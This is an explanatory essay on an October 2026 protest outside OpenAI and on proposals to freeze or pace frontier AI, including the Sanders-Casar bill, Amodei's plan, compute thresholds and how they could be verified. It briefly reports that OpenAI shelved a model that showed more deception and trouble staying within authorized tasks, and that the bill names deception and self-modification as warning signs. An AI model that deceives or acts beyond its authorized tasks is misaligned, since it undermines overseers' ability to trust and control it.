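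Protesters appeal to employees on the idea that a company can't build frontier models if enough of its researchers refuse to. PauseAI used signs in May 2024 to tell staff to quit, and people who worked at the companies were welcome at the July march. There is no good evidence that these appeals led anyone at OpenAI to resign. An Anthropic researcher did resign in September 2026 over what Holdo calls the company's lack of accountability, and other developers expressed support. But people inside these companies have their own reasons to worry, and they know far more about the models than they could learn from a protest sign.

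During the November lockdown, OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing its logo, according to WIRED. This would have made it harder for protesters to identify staff and appeal to them.

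## Why the protesters chose OpenAI

Neither Irreplaceable nor the rally's speakers are known to have explained why they met outside OpenAI. Irreplaceable aimed its publicity at the whole industry. On its home page, it blames "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" in Northern California without naming any. Its walkout page quotes two people from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, along with Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both and wrote in September that "neither company is acting responsibly."

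Local organizers may have chosen the site. Irreplaceable invited people to host their own walkouts, and the Boston students picked the State House. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race had started its July march at OpenAI's headquarters, as Hunter reported, so its organizers knew the site and their supporters could find it. They might have chosen it again out of habit, without any special grievance against the company. Neither of the signs KQED described mentions OpenAI.

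Still, OpenAI was an obvious place to protest that October. In the previous month, it had fired three safety researchers, eight states had sued it, and news had broken that it had shelved a model after poor test results. It had also taken on a disputed Pentagon contract that year, and its president had funded a campaign against AI regulation. There is no evidence that the protesters chose OpenAI for any of these reasons. The firings and the lawsuit probably came too late to affect the date of the walkout, but they could have affected the location, because Irreplaceable's public list still didn't include San Francisco on October 16.

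### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

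The bad result came from OpenAI's own tests, so the dispute is over what it means. OpenAI could present its decision to give up a planned release as a promise kept. Less than three weeks earlier, on September 9, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. His post also described a mandatory alignment check for Astra before the company used it more widely in-house.

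A supporter of a freeze could reply that OpenAI found the problem only after it had built the model, and that the company both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Shelving one model also leaves researchers free to train the next. The protesters demanded a freeze on development, so canceling a release would not have met their demand.

### The fired researchers

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside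 organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job.

OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers whose work includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. Settling the question would require seeing the messages and knowing how OpenAI had handled similar breaches by others.

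The firings could also discourage other employees from speaking up, whoever is right about the cause. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Irreplaceable had reason to care, because much of its case relies on public statements by AI company employees. For example, it quotes Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, on the danger of AI killing everyone.

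### The states' lawsuit

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, six days before the rally. Florida had already sued in June. The new suit alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the complaints accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

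*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the states relied on consumer-protection law and followed a template from New Mexico's case against Meta. This approach lets the states argue that OpenAI misled the public about its product, which is usually easier to prove than that a chatbot caused a particular death.

OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It had some evidence for both claims. Five weeks earlier, Lehane had endorsed a California bill that would require age checks, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by minors, and had pointed to break reminders and "Quiet Hours" in the teenage version of ChatGPT. But the states dispute the company's earlier claims about safety, and good protections in September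 would not show that those claims were true.

The suit concerns a product that people already use, so it has little to do with a freeze. OpenAI could stop building more powerful models without making ChatGPT any safer for a 14-year-old. But the suit may have helped the organizers, because parents who have never thought about superintelligence can understand it.

### The Pentagon contract

The oldest of these disputes began on a Friday in late February 2026, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a contractor. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. The following week, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," as Platformer's *Inside the backlash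 to the AI war machine* reported.

Critics objected that OpenAI had taken work that a rival had given up on principle. Rachel Zubrin, who attended the March picket, told Local News Matters that the contract was "absolutely unforgivable." One sign at the picket read "Sam Altman is watching you."

In a post announcing the deal, Altman said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI announced further safeguards a few days later. If the limits were the same as Anthropic's, it is odd that the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI after dropping Anthropic. The difference may be in the wording or in who decides whether a given use violates the limits, but people outside the two companies and the Pentagon can't easily check.

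The contract was nearly eight months old by October, but it still fit one of Irreplaceable's complaints, that AI companies are "surveilling our communities." The group's walkout page does not connect that complaint to the Pentagon or to OpenAI.

### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

The sign "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" expresses a complaint that AI companies escape democratic control. Political money makes that complaint more concrete, and much of the argument over it involved Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.)

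Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway. Hashim said at the time that its aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation." Hashim is a critic, and his publication Transformer's reporting on the group may have contributed to its troubles, but the spending figures come from the group's own filings with the Federal Election Commission.

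By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, according to Hashim and Irwin. It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group's most recent spending, about $4.65 million in a month, went mostly to races that were not close. It even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

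The group and its affiliates still had more than $20 million in cash, which they could spend in the two weeks before the election. But the group reported no new donations for the quarter that ended on September 30, and Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway regretted ever giving it money. The cash and the spending together come to roughly $50 million, about half of what the group had announced at its launch.

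Brockman had also withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing on internal Slack messages. On June 1, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a company blog post about political advocacy.

OpenAI's post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) separated Brockman's political giving from the company's. OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that it had no employee-funded political committee. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had supported Leading the Future personally. The company said it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations," and that no outside political group spoke for it.

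It would be wrong to describe the super PAC's program as OpenAI's policy, because the company's public positions were different. Leading the Future had backed overriding state AI laws without replacing them with an equivalent federal standard. Lehane, by contrast, called for mandatory national safety rules and said that states should keep legislating until Congress acted. The same post listed the RAISE Act among the state laws OpenAI had supported, so Brockman had funded a group that spent millions against the sponsor of a law his own company supported.

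Hashim and Irwin report that Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, helped found Leading the Future, which makes the separation between the two organizations less clear. OpenAI could truthfully say that it did not direct the group even if one of its executives had helped start it, but a member of Congress might reasonably wonder whether Lehane was calling about OpenAI or the group. OpenAI's employees also seem to have found the distinction unsatisfying, since the June statement did not end the matter.

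The complaint about tech money in politics also applies to Anthropic. It backs Public First, a political group that favors AI safety rules and had just given $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime AI safety advocate running for Congress in San Francisco. Employees of both companies have given to similar causes. People who think unelected companies should not shape elections have as much reason to object to this money as to Brockman's, though those who mainly want regulation may welcome it.

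Hashim's conclusion that no amount of money could overcome voters' wish for AI regulation is stronger than this evidence supports. Some of a super PAC's influence comes from the threat of spending, and a legislator who saw $8.2 million spent to defeat Bores might quietly drop a bill without the group spending any more. Filings would not show that influence, but they do show that the industry's money was divided and that the largest pro-industry fund was struggling, which weakens any claim that tech companies had simply bought Congress.

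### Why not Anthropic or Google?

Earlier marches had also visited Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the freeze would apply to all three companies. If the main worry is that frontier models could kill everyone, it is hard to see why OpenAI deserved a rally more than Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of that danger appears on Irreplaceable's walkout page, works there.

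The other complaints fit OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic had lost a Pentagon contract over limits on surveillance and weapons, its chief executive had called for slower development, and it was paying for campaigns in favor of regulation. A protester could still object that Anthropic is helping to create the danger it warns about. That is a serious charge, but it takes longer to explain to a passerby than a complaint about the company behind ChatGPT.

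Google is also a harder target because most people know it for search, email and phones, so a rally there could be mistaken for a protest about something other than AI. Its headquarters are in Mountain View, well south of San Francisco, though it has offices in the city.

The size of the crowd may have mattered more than any of this. Hundreds of people can fill the streets on a Saturday march past three companies, but two dozen on a Tuesday would have made a thin procession, and some of them would have had to get back to work. They needed a single location, and choosing OpenAI doesn't mean they thought the other companies were better.

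### Protesting at a company to change a law

Two years earlier, an organizer from Stop AI, which was not a partner in the October walkout, made one case for targeting a single company. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, posted before a sit-in planned for October 21, 2024, called the blockade "a doable way to be a thorn in OpenAI's side" that would also draw public attention to reckless AI companies. The organizer thought stopping AI development would take many communities acting together, and intended the sit-in to help them notice the problem.

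The claim that OpenAI attracts attention holds up fairly well. Bishop reported that August's protest at OpenAI's Bellevue office drew national attention. In October, KQED sent a reporter and a photographer to a rally of about two dozen people. The same crowd outside an ordinary office block might have had no coverage. ChatGPT's fame helps, since a headline can mention OpenAI without explaining what it is.

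By gathering outside a company's office, protesters can also be heard by people who could influence the company. Some of OpenAI's staff already agreed with part of the message. In July, more than 1,200 AI workers, including some at OpenAI, had asked Washington for help with a plan to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Brockman's retreat is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can change what its leaders do, at least when the issue is embarrassing and the leader can easily back down.

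It is much weaker evidence for rallies. The employees who objected to Brockman's giving argued with their bosses on Slack, and there is no sign that a crowd outside prompted them. Platformer reported that during the March protest, people who appeared to be OpenAI employees walked in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact." They may have been embarrassed, or disagreed with the protesters, or just reacted as most people do to shouting near a door. After the firings of October 9, an employee who sympathized with the rally might also have hesitated to stop and talk.

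The main objection to protesting at OpenAI is that the company could not have granted the demand. It could stop its own work, but Anthropic, Google and other developers would continue, and customers and researchers might move to them. OpenAI makes a version of this argument itself. "No company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone," Lehane wrote in September, urging Congress to pass safety rules before it adjourned. OpenAI could agree with the protesters that Congress should act and still keep building AI. The national safety law Lehane wants is not a freeze, but that difference is hard to explain on a protest sign.

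On the same day, students at San Diego State University called on the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI, as Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*. It is unclear whether their protest was part of the national walkout. These students chose a target better able to meet their demand, since the university system had signed the contract and could end it or let it lapse. But canceling it would do nothing to slow frontier models beyond costing OpenAI an average of $13 million a year.

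The San Francisco organizers could have found a target closer to Congress as well. The city would elect a new member of the House two weeks later, and AI was already an issue in the race, as Public First's spending for Wiener shows. Protesters outside a candidate's office could have asked for a specific promise on the freeze from someone who might soon vote on it. That rally would probably have attracted fewer cameras. It might also have caused trouble for some of the partners, since charities can't take sides in an election, although they could have put the same question to every candidate.

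OpenAI's office was a sensible place for the group to get noticed, but a protest there was unlikely to win a freeze. Pressure on the company might also affect the law indirectly, by changing what it lobbies for. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI was now supporting some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. The post attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities and does not mention protesters. But OpenAI could also change its position on a federal bill, and its lobbyists have far easier access to Congress than two dozen protesters do.

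## What a freeze on AI would mean

Irreplaceable asked supporters to walk out on October 20, 2026, and to sign a petition titled "Freeze AI Now," which it calls "the demand" on its walkout page. A rule that put this demand into effect would have to specify what must stop, who must stop it, how long the freeze would last and what would end it.

The slogan doesn't specify any of that, and the publicity specifies only part of it. KQED described the demand as a pause on the development of artificial intelligence. Read literally, that would prevent a hospital from improving the software that reads its X-rays. The organizers almost certainly meant frontier models, since the people quoted on the walkout page were warning about those. But a law would have to define which models it covers more precisely than the term "AI" does.

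The protesters were a little clearer about who would have to stop. They addressed Congress, whose laws bind American companies, but that doesn't settle how foreign developers would be treated. The freeze has no fixed length. It would end when the public and Congress had set guardrails, but there is no test for whether they had done so. Congress could pass a weak law within a month and declare the condition met, or it could argue for ten years while the freeze continued.

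Such a broad demand is easy to support, but its vagueness also lets a member of Congress who has endorsed the slogan vote for almost anything and claim to have kept the promise.

### The nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable borrowed its slogan from the nuclear freeze campaign, which had a more exact proposal. Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," written in 1980, proposed a halt by both the United States and the Soviet Union that would cover nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Each government could check much of what the other was doing, because seismometers can detect underground tests and satellites can photograph missile silos, but production was harder to detect.

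After the 59 percent vote in western Massachusetts, similar measures passed almost everywhere people voted on them, in places that together had about a third of the American electorate. The Central Park march of June 12, 1982, was then the largest protest in American history.

Irreplaceable's walkout page goes on to say that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." They eventually did, but without adopting a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one that October. In November the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986. In December 1987, five and a half years after the march, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev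 signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles.

Historians disagree about how much the marchers had to do with it. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives the movement a large share of the credit for pushing Reagan toward negotiation. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis puts more weight on Reagan's loathing of nuclear weapons and Gorbachev's willingness to abandon old Soviet positions after taking power in 1985. Many of Reagan's admirers instead credit his arms buildup, which they think convinced Moscow that it couldn't keep up.

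Judging by the dates, the freeze campaign seems to have helped change what Reagan said and when he started negotiating, which is a modest version of Wittner's case. In April 1982, with the movement growing fast, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and told those who protested against it, "I'm with you." In May he proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles. Both came before the Central Park march, so the march can't have caused them, but the wider movement could have. The movement is much harder to credit with the 1987 treaty, because by then it had shrunk and the Soviet Union had a new leader. Irreplaceable's version, in which a million people gather and the superpowers back down, leaves out the five years between the march and the treaty.

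Even with better history, the comparison with AI would have limits. Forsberg's nuclear freeze needed two governments to agree, while a freeze on AI would have to hold for private companies in at least two countries. Some of those companies publish their models for anyone to download. Inspectors can count weapons, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy onto a set of drives in an afternoon, and satellites can't detect the copying.

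Nuclear weapons also earned their owners no money. A halt to new warheads would have cost defense contractors some business, but it wouldn't have taken a useful product away from anyone. Unlike a frozen arsenal, a frozen AI model can become more capable as people write better software around it. AI could therefore keep getting more powerful even if everyone obeyed a freeze on training, although probably much more slowly.

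The comparison partly holds. Companies train frontier models in a small number of large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count the chips inside. Most serious proposals for limiting AI development therefore set their limits in computing power.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

A bill close to what the protesters wanted already existed when they asked Congress to act. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released the full bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

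The pause is the part that resembles the rally's freeze. It would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). (An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.) The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

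The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low for 2026. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The bill would therefore pause work on systems far weaker than the ones that frightened its sponsors. As Casar said, it would not pause all AI, because most AI programs use much less computing power, but it would reach well beyond the few most capable models. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold only to decide which general-purpose models get extra scrutiny. A US Senate bill on testing advanced AI has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket.

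The end of the pause depends on a department that does not exist. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At that pace, the AI pause would last about two and a half years. A president who disliked regulation and left the department half-staffed would prolong the pause, while one who wanted to end it could rush out a few weak rules.

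The ban on superintelligence is harder to interpret. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, Astra may already meet the bill's definition, in which case the bill would require the government to destroy it.

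As Stan describes it, the definition in the later text covers a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. This is narrower because matching human performance is no longer enough, but the result still depends on which people the system is compared with. A model could outscore the average adult on most written tests and still score below a specialist on nearly all of them. A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It is closer to what people fear, but a regulator would struggle to test for it safely.

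News reports also differ over the bill's "precursor" abilities, which include deceiving people, modifying a system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call reported that the bill would ban systems that display these abilities, while Stan reported that the bill's summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because current models can already deceive people, and OpenAI shelved a model in September partly over deception. A ban would make some existing models illegal, while a list of warning signs would only guide regulators' monitoring.

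People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty," a phrase that usually means the government dissolves the company.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill anyway. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much smaller measures.

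Not everyone who wanted AI regulation supported the Sanders-Casar bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023, thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. But he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because its ban was permanent and unilateral. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach." Both objections are mainly to the ban. A bill containing only the pause would be closer to the October demand and might have had more support.

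### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter asking Washington to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its 1,224 signers left open whether anyone should use those tools yet, although ABC7 News described the letter as a call for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the full text.

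According to the letter, AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to slow AI development to gain time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to one count of signers that Mowshowitz reproduced, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are based on employee totals from LinkedIn. The shares were small, but the signers were unusually senior and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

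Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, criticized the letter for "softpedaling." He thought the security measures and oversight it discussed would be useless against machines that could improve themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was worse than the letter suggested but defended the mild wording, because fewer people would have signed a stronger letter. The Irreplaceable petition similarly left out details so that more people could sign.

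In February, Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed too, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In September he went further and called for AI companies to slow down. He gave details in November, a few weeks after the rally, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law requiring frontier companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

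The waiting period is aimed at the main concern in the letter, AI that speeds up the building of better AI. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days. If all work stopped for another 60 to 90 days each time, the cycle would stretch to between 240 and 270 days, and progress would fall to between two thirds and three quarters of its former speed. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because staff could use the wait to prepare data, build data centers and run experiments with older models.

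### One company under four rules

| Proposal | What it covers | What triggers it | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable's freeze | More powerful AI, with the threshold left open | An act of Congress | Left to Congress | When the public and Congress have set guardrails |
| Stop the AI Race's conditional pause | Training of new frontier models | Agreement by the main rivals | The companies, by keeping their promises | Left to the companies |
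| Sanders-Casar bill | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, plus superintelligence | The bill becoming law | A new federal department, with prison terms and company closures | When the department has staff and rules; the superintelligence ban is permanent |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Frontier companies | Risky training runs and much stronger models | Outside evaluators and the federal government | After 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model; the other rules continue |

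The differences are easier to see in the case of a hypothetical American company that has just finished training a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company wants to sell access to the model next month and then train a successor with ten times as much computing power.

Irreplaceable's freeze would stop the successor, which is plainly a more powerful system. The freeze's effect on the finished model is less clear. The company could release that model if "development" ends when training ends, but not if development includes the testing and adjustment that companies do before a release. The slogan supports either reading, so a judge would need more detailed wording to decide.

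A conditional pause would permit both steps until the company's main rivals had made the same promise. After that, the company could not train the successor, but it could probably still release the finished model, because Stop the AI Race wants to halt new frontier training but keep existing models available. Rivals would quarrel over whether a model the public has never used counts as "existing." A company with an impressive model nearly ready would have a strong reason to delay its promise by a few weeks.

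The Sanders-Casar bill would stop the successor as soon as the bill became law. It would very likely stop the release as well, because the model is over the threshold and the department that is supposed to approve releases wouldn't have opened yet. Once the department was running, the company could apply for a charter, file its plans and seek approval for each model. If the department decided that either model counted as superintelligence, it couldn't approve that model and would supervise the model's destruction.

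Under Amodei's plan, the company could release the model after assessing its risks and letting outsiders test it. It could also train the successor unless the government blocked the run. If the finished model was much stronger than the one before it, the company would have to wait two or three months before using it to help develop the successor. The company might avoid that wait if its engineers used an older model instead. The employees' letter, which asks only for tools, would not delay the release or the training.

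The proposals differ most on the successor. Under Amodei's plan, a company would expect to build it but would have to show that doing so was safe enough. The other proposals would stop it, although Stop the AI Race's would do so only after the company's rivals had agreed.

Sanders and Casar don't trust companies to decide these things alone, and they have some grounds. OpenAI and Meta had each promised to halt development if a technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The office wrote on September 3 that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That criticism was slightly less accurate by the end of the month, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

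### Checking a limit on computing power

A rule based on computing power is only as good as the measurement behind it. Fortunately, anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate the amount. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words it is trained on). A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion tokens comes out just over 10²⁵. The company knows both figures before it begins, so it would know in advance whether it needed permission.

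An inspector who didn't trust the company could estimate the computation from its chips instead. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs might get 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the bill's threshold in 29 days. The successor in the example above, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take the same chips about four years. With 100,000 chips it would take about five months, but they would draw roughly 150 megawatts with cooling, which is difficult to hide from a utility. Newer chips are faster and would reduce these numbers, but a training run of this size would still need a very large installation.

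Counting a company's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not whether it trained a new model or answered customers' questions. A full data center looks much the same from outside in either case. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Companies would keep records of every large training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward to prevent secret stockpiles.

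Such a system would take years to set up fully, partly because companies have already installed huge numbers of chips that lack the necessary features. If a freeze began tomorrow, inspectors would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as company records, electricity bills, visits to data centers and reports from employees willing to disclose a violation. That might be enough to monitor the handful of American companies able to train at the frontier. They employ thousands of people, many of whom would have to keep quiet about a secret training run while risking 20 years in prison. Inspectors would have far weaker evidence about a military program in another country.

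Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year. If efficiency doubled annually, a model trained just under the limit after three years would be about as capable as one trained with eight times the limit at the start. A company can also make a model more useful after training by giving it longer to work on each problem. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more universities and small firms. They could instead test abilities directly, as Amodei's plan would. That would be a closer measure of the danger, but a company has to build a model before anyone can test it.

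Computing limits and tests work better together. The government can use a computing limit to identify which training runs to examine before they start, then test the resulting models. A strict freeze would rely almost entirely on the computing limit, making it simpler to enforce but more likely to stop harmless projects.

### China

The most common objection to a freeze is that China would not stop. President Trump said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

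Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, to the AI companies. Each of two rivals does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it takes the lead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other races. So both race, even though each would prefer that both slow down. A law can solve this problem between American companies by punishing the ones that race, but Congress has no such power over Chinese companies.

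In reply, Sanders told Cappelletti that Reagan was an "arch-conservative" who still sat down with a communist to negotiate a nuclear treaty. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls, which restrict sales of products such as advanced chips, to make superintelligence harder to build elsewhere. But Reagan did not freeze American weapons before negotiating. The Sanders-Casar pause, which Marcus called unilateral, would start in the United States at once, whether or not China had agreed to anything.

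Supporters of a freeze have a better reply in Trump's own words. If the United States leads by a lot, it can stop for a while without losing the lead. This argument supports a freeze with a time limit shorter than the lead, but is a weak case for one that lasts until Congress agrees.

The strength of the China objection depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. If it could, coming second might be disastrous, but if nobody could, coming first would be no better. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter fearing that "no nation will win" an international race. People who share that fear will find the objection much less persuasive, but even they eventually need an agreement with China, because an uncontrollable system built in Shanghai would be as dangerous to Americans as one built in San Francisco.

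### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A pact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building better models could look like such an agreement, whatever the motive. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, mentioned antitrust as one difficulty of a coordinated slowdown.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, and companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would benefit them. But the suit gives any chief executive a legal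 excuse to refuse the promise that Stop the AI Race wants.

The objection is strong against a conditional pause but weak against the October demand, because companies don't need an agreement with each other if Congress orders them to stop. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements. Avoiding the objection is a good practical reason for Stop the AI Race to join a campaign aimed at Congress, whether or not it was the group's actual reason.

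### What people would give up

A freeze would delay whatever good the next models might do. Casar hoped that AI would lead to "medical breakthroughs," and one OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to make sure a pause didn't last forever, for the sake of ending death and disease. Money is also at stake. Axios called the construction of AI data centers the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and much of that bet is on models that nobody has trained yet.

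Supporters of a freeze can reply that existing models would stay available and that companies have barely begun to use them well. Many scientific programs would also fall below the limit. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used less than a thousandth of the computing power at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins. But general-purpose models now do scientific work too, so a freeze could still delay the discovery of new drugs, and some patients would die before those drugs arrived.

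How much delay is worth accepting depends mostly on how dangerous the next models are. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade should accept years of delay for even a modest reduction in that risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand should probably refuse, even if they agree with the first person on every fact about medicine and the economy.

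### Entrenching the leaders

A freeze might also protect the companies that protesters most dislike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would start the freeze with the best models, and no newcomer could legally train a better one. They could keep selling those models while spending much less on research. The rules that followed might also favor them, because large companies can pay for lawyers and evaluators more easily than start-ups can. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

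The Sanders-Casar pause would let smaller companies keep developing models up to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the gap between them and the leaders should narrow. But the leaders' finished models are already far above that threshold, and the pause would stop other companies from building models to match them. If a freeze lasted several years, that advantage could become very profitable.

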